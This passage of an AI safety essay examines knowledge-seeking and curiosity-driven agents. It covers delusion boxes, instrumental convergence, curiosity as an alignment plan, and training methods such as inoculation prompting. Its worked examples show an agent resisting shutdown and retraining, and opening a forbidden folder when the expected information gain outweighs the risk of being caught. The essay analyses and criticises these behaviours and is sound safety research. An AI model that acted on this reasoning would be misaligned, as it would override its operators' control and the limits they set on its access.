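The reward-seeker switches to the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will switch at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1 / (2 − r). For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is about 67%.

The knowledge-seeker has no such incentive. It already knows what it told the box to display, so the display can't help it rule out any more possible worlds, and the box hides the real observations that could. In the interview, Orseau suggests that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake in this way, though he isn't certain.

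Ring and Orseau give arguments for these results but don't present them as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker assumes it already knows how its environment works, and they expect a version that has to learn this to behave similarly. The result also depends on the agent wanting knowledge itself. A model that wants a grader to judge that it has closed a knowledge gap is a reward-seeker, and could use the box to show itself a favourable verdict.

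They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers intended. But an agent can behave as intended and still be unsafe. A reward-seeker with a working delusion box needs little from the outside world except to be left alone, while a knowledge-seeker has to keep investigating the world that people live in.

### Staying alive in order to learn

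In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeker that has fixed its reward at the maximum can then lose that reward only if its code changes, so it still has a reason to avoid interference. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival.

The knowledge-seeker must also protect its code, because an altered version might stop choosing informative actions. This makes it somewhat more timid, but it values survival only for what it can learn. It would gain zero bits from running safely for 1,000 years in a sealed vault with nothing new to observe. Suppose 8 bits remain to be learned. A safe investigation would reveal 2 of them, while a dangerous one would reveal all 8 but have a 50% chance of destroying the agent before it learned anything. The dangerous one yields 4 bits on average,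 so the agent chooses it. An agent that cared only about survival would refuse the dangerous option, and Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments it would stop exploring altogether.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a certain kind of thorough exploration is eventually fatal. Their theorem is about reward-seeking agents that are asymptotically optimal, which means that in any computable world, the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. An agent that has lost an arm can still meet this standard by doing as well as a one-armed agent can.

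The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's expected future reward ever closer to the maximum. Under these conditions, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Inaccessible means, roughly, that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities with some fixed chance of causing the event. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent free to act in the world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer seriously harm itself.

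The proof relies on the fact that, for any plan, such as jumping off a roof, the agent can't rule out a computable world that matches the real one exactly until the agent has carried out the plan one more time, and then gives it maximum reward forever. An agent that has given up on the plan would miss this reward, which would break its guarantee for that world. So the agent has to keep trying every plan as long as it keeps getting the chance. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

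One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, although an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to.

Despite its title, the paper doesn't prove that an agent with knowledge as its final goal will destroy itself. Such an agent doesn't have to try everything. It compares what it would learn from an action with what that action would prevent it from learning, and Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. But it can weigh only the dangers it recognises, and it could still enter a trap it considered unlikely.

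An agent that maximises expected reward can also stop exploring while it still has something to learn. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of ½. A second button gives 0 until it switches to 1 at some unknown time, and there is a 50% chance that it never switches. Trying the second button at the start is worthwhile, because there is a 25% chance that it already works. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever work is only 1 in 103, so the agent does better to give up on it permanently. A knowledge-seeker would keep pressing the second button, because it would learn nothing from pressing the first.

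The theorem holds for any event, not only the agent's destruction. An asymptotically optimal agent with opportunities to poison a city's water supply will eventually do so unless those opportunities end.

### What it would need from the world

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, lists self-preservation, resource acquisition, power-seeking and self-improvement among the usual examples. He explains them with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which covers conditions that are necessary only for a particular end, as a saw has to be hard in order to cut.

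A knowledge-seeking agent would resist shutdown if it expected to learn more by resisting than by complying. Suppose the agent has 8 bits left to learn and its operator is about to switch it off. If it complies, it will learn nothing more. If resisting has a 30% chance of success and failure leaves it no worse off, it can expect to learn 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 bits by resisting. It would therefore resist, because it has no other goal that would favor complying.

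The agent would treat limits on its access similarly. Suppose 3 of the 8 bits are in a folder that the agent has been told not to open, and its operator will shut it down if it is caught. With a 50% chance of being caught, opening the folder yields 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 bits on average, against 5 bits for leaving it closed, so the agent opens it. With a 70% chance, opening it yields only 4.5 bits on average, so the agent leaves it closed. The prohibition affects the agent's choice only through the risk of being shut down.

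The agent would want computing power, instruments and money only as far as they help it learn, and it would resist retraining that gave it a different goal. These incentives shrink as it approaches the limit of what it can learn. With 0.1 bits left to learn, the same attempt to avoid shutdown is worth only 0.03 bits, but the agent still has a reason to resist if resisting has no downside.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that conclusions like these are often inflated into something much stronger. He separates three claims about things such as power or survival:

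- They would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
- Those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his aims, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim doesn't follow from the second either, since most people want some money but very few try to take over the world.

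The first of these gaps doesn't exist for a pure knowledge-seeker, which by definition has no competing values. The second partly remains, because even an agent with no scruples would disempower humanity only if it expected to learn more that way, and the attempt might fail or destroy what it wanted to study. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could close off options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with. That would be a real loss for an agent that wants to learn.

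Thorstad also criticises attempts to derive power-seeking by counting goals. His main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Krakovna and Kramár later built on. The theorem holds, roughly, that most ways of assigning values to an agent's possible states favour keeping more options open, and so avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so by the same counting method most goals would favour going there. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, then the number of options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

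This objection doesn't affect the argument about a knowledge-seeker, which depends on what the agent wants and not on a count of possible goals. A knowledge-seeker would refuse Dreamland however many states it had, because it would soon learn nothing more from counting sheep. But the argument applies only to an agent with this goal, and Thorstad doubts that training would make a model that understands human morality so single-minded. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

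The refusal is weak evidence about what agents will do in the middle of a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on far more capable models, and they pursued access at other people's expense even though knowledge was not their only goal. Their behavior supports Thorstad's second claim for these agents, but not the third.

### Would it keep people because they are interesting?

When Elon Musk launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023, he argued that curiosity could make an AI safe. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes his argument. Musk expected a "maximally curious" AI to be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because then someone has to decide whose morality to use.

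The theory of knowledge-seeking agents gives this argument some support. A knowledge-seeker avoids losing information irreversibly, as it would if it destroyed the only known civilisation before understanding it. People also keep producing new things to learn about. As long as the agent expected to learn more from people than from whatever would replace them, it would have a reason to keep some of them.

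An agent that wants only information could have a reason to keep people around without having a reason to treat them well. Alexander points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Watching a well-fed town would not show the agent how people behave when they lack food. To learn that, it would have to cause a famine or find some other way.

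An agent can also lose interest in something once it has little left to learn from it. Alexander mentions colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats that scientists set up to see what would happen. Once they had found out, the scientists went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. Schmidhuber's listener has no interest in a song he has already heard ten times. Alexander expects that a curious superintelligence would scan everyone, study simulations of them that take few resources to run, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

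In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an artificial superintelligence that valued truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths.

How much this matters depends on whether people compete with the agent's other projects for resources. Suppose a valley has room for either a town or a physics detector. In the first year, the agent expects to learn 5 bits from the town and 3 from the detector, so it keeps the town. Ten years later it understands the townspeople well and expects only 2 bits a year from them, so it builds the detector. If it could put an equally good detector in an empty valley, the town could stay. But an agent that cared only about knowledge would clear the town to gain 0.01 bits, because it would value the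 people there only as a source of information. Musk's argument therefore holds only if people always remain the most informative use of everything they depend on.

It also depends on what exactly the AI is curious about. Alexander describes an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and empties the solar system so that it can be certain. He also describes one that values complexity and replaces people with random noise, which is more complex. These are different goals, and neither is information gain:

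| What the agent wants | What it has reason to do with people |
|---|---|
| Surprising observations | Replace them with noise once they become more predictable than noise |
| Certainty about the state of the world | Remove them, because they make the world harder to predict |
| Information gain | Study them, by experiment if necessary, until something else would teach it more |

In the interview, Orseau similarly distinguishes a knowledge-seeker from an agent that wants only to be able to predict its future. The predictor could jump into a trap where every observation is the same, while a knowledge-seeker would see no value in that. So Alexander's two examples aren't objections to the agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed, although his points about experiments and simulations are objections to it.

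Alexander likes the idea of an AI that tries to understand the universe, but he doesn't want that goal to be the whole plan for making it safe. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, which could include an order to be as curious as possible. If it then started vivisecting people, Musk could tell it to stop. An AI with knowledge as its final goal would have a reason to ignore him, because stopping would leave the experiment unfinished.

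## Training choices that would produce or prevent a drive

A language model is more likely to develop a slight preference for discovery than to have knowledge as its only goal. Developers could strengthen or weaken that preference through choices they already make, such as what to reward, how much to penalise searches and which tasks to train on. No known study has measured how any of these choices affects an exploratory drive, so predictions have to be based on the incentives each choice creates and on experiments in which similar choices changed other behaviour.

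### Paying for information

Rewarding an agent for information whether or not it helps with the task is the training choice most likely to produce a drive. Suppose a developer gives an agent 0.5 points for each bit it learns and deducts 0.3 for each search. Searching for and reading an irrelevant page that yields 2 bits then earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 points, so training makes the agent more likely to do this. At 0.1 points per bit, the agent would lose 0.1 points on the same page, and the bonus would change its choice only when the options were otherwise almost equally rewarding.

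The reward formula affects what the agent learns to seek. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine with an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play keeps the display on, showing digits and colours whose randomness the agent already understands, but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring.

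The first observation carries 2 bits of surprisal on average in either mode. After that, each new display reading adds 1 bit in play mode and nothing in inspection mode. An agent rewarded for surprisal therefore gets the most reward by skipping the inspection, however much it values the future. The same is true of an agent rewarded for rare observations, if its reward covers at least 64 steps, and of one rewarded for having influence over what it sees. Yet inspection is strictly more informative, because anyone with the inspecting agent's record could simulate what the playing agent would have seen, but not the reverse. The simulation is possible because the display follows known rules and both agents can hear the alarm.

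Even a reward for changes in belief can favor a slow, incomplete inquiry over a complete answer. One formula that Viteri and colleagues examine adds up how far every probability moves. Suppose there are 16 equally likely possibilities. An observation that identifies the true one raises its probability by 15/16 and lowers the others by a total of 15/16, which earns 1.875. Two yes-or-no tests that each halve the possibilities earn 1 each, for a total of 2, although four possibilities remain. An agent trained on this reward would therefore prefer the two tests. Information gain ranks the options correctly, with 4 bits for the complete answer and 2 for the tests.

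These results describe the best strategy under each reward, but a trained model may fall well short of it. A bonus can also be useful when success is rare, as in Burda and colleagues' maze. A developer who needs one could use the kind that Lidayan, Dennis and Russell identify, whose points are later subtracted so that the best strategy stays the same.

### Ending the bonus early

If the exploration bonus lasts until the end of training, it keeps rewarding useless searches until then. Ending it sooner stops reinforcing the habit but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose an agent opens irrelevant files in 60% of its runs when the bonus ends. If opening them doesn't affect the score, later training doesn't reward opening fewer. If each irrelevant file lowers the score by even 0.05 points, runs that skip them score higher, and the habit should weaken.

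Byrnes expects a curiosity drive to be needed mainly early in training, and compares it to an innate drive to protect the queen in chess. AlphaZero, which taught itself by playing, works well without such a drive. A critic in the same discussion objected that an AI without curiosity might overlook a fire hose or fail to notice that the floor was hot. Byrnes replied that if people can see that the AI isn't updating its decisions enough, a sufficiently smart AI can also detect this and correct for it.

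The comparison works best where mistakes show up in the score, as in chess. But an agent that never opens the file with the better answer may never find out that it missed anything. Byrnes is also describing an AI that keeps learning from an innate reward, whereas any taste a language model got from a bonus would already be in its fixed weights.

Ending the bonus needn't reduce capability, since Dai and colleagues got their best maths results by removing it abruptly. But later training can hide a behaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Harmful answers almost vanished on standard questions, but were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt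 asked for a reply formatted as code. The rate is low and the behaviour isn't curiosity, but it would still be sensible to look for a leftover drive with prompts that resemble the phase when the bonus applied.

### Rewarding results and charging for searches

A developer can leave out the bonus and reward only the result of the task. Finding useless information then earns nothing, which removes the most direct route to a drive. But Tang and colleagues trained agents with this kind of reward, and the agents still learned to search on almost every question. Rewarding only the result also leaves in place any interest in discovery that the model learned from human text.

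Charging for each search does discourage useless ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a formula for an ideal investigator that pays for its experiments:

V(H) = the lowest value, over all experiments e, of c(e) + Σ P(o | e, H) × V(H after o)

Here H is the set of explanations not yet ruled out, c(e) is the cost of experiment e, and the sum runs over its possible outcomes o. V(H) is the lowest expected cost of finishing the investigation, which is zero once the remaining explanations no longer need to be told apart.

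Suppose a pump has four equally likely faults, two that require a new seal and two that require a new motor. A test that costs 1 separates the seal faults from the motor faults. The mechanic can then order the right part, so V is zero and the total cost is 1. An agent whose goal was to identify the exact fault would set V to zero only when one possible fault was left, so it would run a second test.

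The full calculation usually takes too much computation. A common shortcut is to pick whichever experiment is expected to yield the most information, but information gain alone doesn't determine when the answer is good enough, so a developer has to add a stopping rule. Making an investigator economize doesn't necessarily make it worse. The same paper reports that the original Robot Scientist, described in 2004, chose experiments about as well as people did and far more efficiently than a strategy of always picking the cheapest. In Tang and colleagues' largest model, the deduction for unneeded searches came with only a small loss of accuracy.

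A fixed penalty on searches can leave a small drive in place. Suppose the drive makes closing a useless gap worth 0.15 points to a model, and each search carries a penalty of 0.1. The model searches and loses reward, so training weakens the drive. Once closing the gap is worth only 0.09 points to the model, it stops searching, and training does little to weaken the drive further. If people then use the model without a search penalty, it will look up useless facts again. Varying the penalty during training, sometimes down to almost nothing, should leave a weaker drive. A penalty can also suppress exploration that would raise reward on a later attempt, unless the reward counts later attempts too, as Jiang and colleagues' does.

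### Practising on gaps worth leaving open

If every knowledge gap in training matters to the task, a penalty for filling gaps can't teach a model which ones are worth filling. Filling gaps would always coincide with success, so the model could come to pursue it as a goal.

Other experiments show that models readily learn coincidences of this kind. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B on maths problems where the user always proposed the right answer and the reply began by praising the user. The model then agreed with users who were wrong. They also trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance came with a high score, and its accuracy fell when the test reversed the pattern. Agreeing with people is a much simpler disposition than wanting to know things, and both models learned by imitation. These results support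 the claim that models learn what always accompanies the right response, but not the further claim that it becomes a final goal.

The obvious way to prevent such a drive is to include gaps in training that the model should leave alone, but a handful may not be enough. Suppose closing a useful gap earns 1 point, each search subtracts 0.1, and a model that tries to be selective wrongly skips 2% of useful gaps. The model loses 0.9 points for each useful gap it skips.

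| Share of gaps that matter | Average loss per gap if the model closes all of them | Average loss per gap if it is selective |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.018 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 80% | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.009 |

With these numbers, a model earns more reward by being selective only when fewer than about 85% of the gaps matter. Above that, it earns more by closing every gap, including the useless ones.

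The practice tasks also need different reasons for leaving a gap open. An agent trained only to ignore irrelevant facts has not practiced abandoning a relevant search, as it must when a user tells it to stop. Access to private files needs its own scoring. Suppose an answer earns 1 point, asking permission loses 0.1, opening a private file without permission loses 2, and users agree 60% of the time. Asking then earns an average of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points, compared with −1 for opening the file without permission and 0 for leaving it closed. If the training contained only private files, the agent might learn to ask about public ones too. These tasks take work to design, and the agent may learn to give up or ask too readily.

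Mixing the two kinds of task could also teach a narrower lesson than the developer intended. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to three ordinary questions, including what to do when bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful. Similarly, if irrelevant gaps appear only in document searches, a model might learn restraint only there.

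### One model explores, another learns

A developer could keep the bonus but give it only to a separate explorer model. The explorer would be rewarded for new information and try many approaches, and the developer would train a second model on whatever turned out to be useful. The second model would never receive the bonus, just as the language model in Levy and colleagues' system never received the reward for surprise.

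How well this protects the second model depends on its training data. If a useful run contains 20 searches and 8 are detours, training on the whole run teaches the detours too. Training only on the findings, such as a list of facts or a working program, gives the model no searches to imitate. But it also teaches the model nothing about how to investigate, so the model may do well on problems the explorer covered and badly on others. The developer also has to train two models.

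Filtering may not be enough if both models start from the same base. A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has no visible connection to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025, not the Wichers and colleagues paper with the same main title) found early signs that a prompt used only in training can reduce the effect. No known study has tested whether curiosity spreads between models this way.

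### Asking for curiosity during training

Both papers use inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model in its training prompts to show the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they began each training prompt with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered unrelated questions in English, though still often in capitals.

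They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. For example, if an instruction raises the probability of a useless search from 1% to 50%, the surprisal of that search falls from 6.6 bits to 1 bit, and a model learning to imitate it needs much less correction.

No known inoculation study has tested exploration. A developer could try it by training a search agent with an instruction such as "You want to know everything, whether or not it matters", then removing the instruction. The wording would need care, because it seems to affect which trait is suppressed. Naming Spanish in the prompt removed the habit of answering in Spanish. But in another of Tan and colleagues' experiments, a prompt describing an evil assistant almost eliminated the broadly malicious behavior that comes from training on insecure code,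 while the models still wrote insecure code. By analogy, an instruction to search often might suppress searching, while one describing a boundless appetite for knowledge might suppress the appetite but leave the agent able to search well.

Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation caused little loss of capability in four settings. With the best-worded prompts, a model trained entirely on code that cheated its tests wrote correct solutions more often than it had before that training. But replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" in one prompt greatly weakened the effect. The prompts that brought out a behaviour most strongly before training usually inoculated best against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases checked.

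That could be a problem for curiosity, because adding "Be curious" barely changed what Engländer and colleagues' agents did. A developer should therefore pick an instruction that demonstrably makes the model look up useless things. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to elicit behaviours such as bad medical advice, perhaps because the models refuse harmful requests. Refusal is unlikely to be an obstacle for curiosity, since few models would refuse to read more.

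Reinforcement learning complicates inoculation because the model produces its own training runs. An instruction to be curious would cause more useless searches. Some of these would occur in successful runs, and training would then make them more likely. Wichers and colleagues, who tested only imitation, suggest collecting responses under the ordinary prompt and adding the instruction only when updating the weights. Inoculation can work in reinforcement learning, at least against other behaviours. In a test with two training tasks, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that an inoculation prompt reduced misalignment more than the paper's own alternative did. The inoculated model's ability to follow instructions improved steadily during training and was about the same with and without the prompt.

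The biggest doubt about inoculation is whether it removes the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code, and found that a harmless-looking prompt, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", could bring back the misaligned answers, though it had no such effect on the original model. In a different experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from its own responses, as it would in reinforcement learning, and only the exact training instruction still had an effect. With that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a version that had learned from another model's responses.

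This weakness matters for a research agent because its users will often ask it to be thorough or to find out everything it can. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a way to look for risky requests. In Qwen2.5 models, prompts revived an inoculated behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the revival better than similarity of wording did. The result is a correlation in two behaviours, but a developer could use the same measurement to choose which prompts to test first.

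### Explaining without acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic system, "Scientist AI", that would learn to explain a fixed body of data and estimate the probability that a statement is true. It would treat a sentence in a book as evidence that somebody wrote it, whether or not the sentence is true. Since nothing it does in training would affect what data it receives, no update could reward it for seeking out information.

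A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. It proves that, under stated assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The guarantee covers goals that arise inside the predictor, but not an agent that someone builds around it. The design also needs a way to turn ordinary text into statements with sources attached. The paper specifies what this step must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

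The 2025 design also has a separate component for choosing experiments, which people then carry out. The system proposes an experiment, picks a theory it rates as plausible and simulates the result that theory predicts. From many simulations, one network learns to estimate how much information an experiment would yield. An experiment generator then learns to propose experiments with higher estimates more often. If three experiments are expected to yield 4, 2 and 1 bits and the generator chooses in proportion, it proposes them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time.

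In the Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues, the component that generates experiments is trained on the same reward that defines a knowledge-seeking agent. Its position is very different from that agent's, because it works from simulated results, proposes experiments without running them, and belongs to a system designed to keep no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues still warn that an informative experiment may be harmful, so the Scientist AI would also have to screen the proposals. They add that a system that designs experiments to reduce uncertainty might propose tampering with its sources of information. They would rule this out by treating the system's own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

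*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world, and no channel through which a user could give it one. Suppose one theory gives a drug a 90% chance of working, another gives it 10%, and past data support them equally. The system would answer 50% and do nothing further. This description is consistent with an experiment generator inside the same system only if the generator is a separate tool that people can add or remove.

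If a laboratory automatically ran each proposed experiment and fed the results back to the predictor, the whole system would keep gathering information even if the predictor had no preferences. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that the same mathematics can be used to build an agent with similar guarantees. Whether such an agent behaved as if it had an exploratory drive would depend largely on its stopping rule. An agent that minimised V(H) would stop once it no longer needed to distinguish between the remaining explanations, while one that maximised information gain would keep experimenting. Having people run the experiments avoids this problem but slows research.

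### A proposed experiment

A proposed experiment would test two of these choices together by crossing the type of reward with the usefulness of the gaps, giving four training conditions. Under the gap reward, a model earns 1 point for each gap it names and closes with a correct fact. Under the task reward, it earns 2 points for a correct final answer. Every task contains two gaps. The answer depends on both in the "always useful" tasks and on only one in the "sometimes useful" tasks. Each search deducts 0.1 points in every condition, so closing an irrelevant gap with one search earns 0.9 points under the gap reward and loses 0.1 under the task reward.

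The experimenter trains ten copies of the same model in each condition, with different random seeds, because otherwise identical training can have very different results. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' inoculation experiments, the same prompt triggered an unwanted persona in 0% of replies from some copies and 90% from others.

After training, the experimenter fixes the weights and gives the 40 trained models and the starting model new kinds of task. When a model submits its answer, a program displays a message that the answer has earned 20 points and that nothing the model does now can raise the score. The program then offers to reveal an unexplained fact from the task in exchange for 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 points. For each model, the experimenter records the highest number of points at which it accepts the offer at least half the time.

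Making the offer after scoring matters because models from the "always useful" conditions have never encountered an irrelevant gap. If the offer came during the task, they might give up points because they wrongly expected the fact to help. To check that the models understand the trade, the program also offers them useful facts before they answer. A model should give up 0.5 points, but not 2, for a fact that would add 1 point to its score.

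The experimenter gives every model the same prompts, with no mention of curiosity, then repeats the whole test with "You are naturally curious" in every prompt. The experimenter compares models only under the same wording, because a difference between prompts could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of training.

The table gives the change that each hypothesis predicts in the highest accepted price, compared with the starting model:

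| Hypothesis | Gap reward, always useful | Gap reward, sometimes useful | Task reward, always useful | Task reward, sometimes useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training teaches only a skill | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Models come to want what earns reward directly | Rises | Rises | No change | No change |
| Models come to want whatever always accompanies reward | Rises | Rises | Rises | No change |

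Models trained on the task reward with gaps that always matter to the task are the most informative. If they give up more for information than the starting model does, then gap-filling training can create a drive without any bonus for information, and adding irrelevant gaps to the training should help prevent it. If only the models trained on the gap reward give up more, developers should worry mainly about bonuses.

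Alternatively, the starting model and the trained models might all pay 0.5 points, which would suggest that the preference came from earlier training, probably on human text. Or some models might accept at every price, even 2 points. That would look more like a habit of accepting offers, which the experimenter could check by selling something that contains no information, such as a blank page.

The same test could compare the other choices by adding one group whose bonus ends halfway through training and another whose training prompts include an inoculation instruction. For the inoculated group, the experimenter should add requests for thorough research to the test prompts, since those are the most likely to bring the behaviour back.
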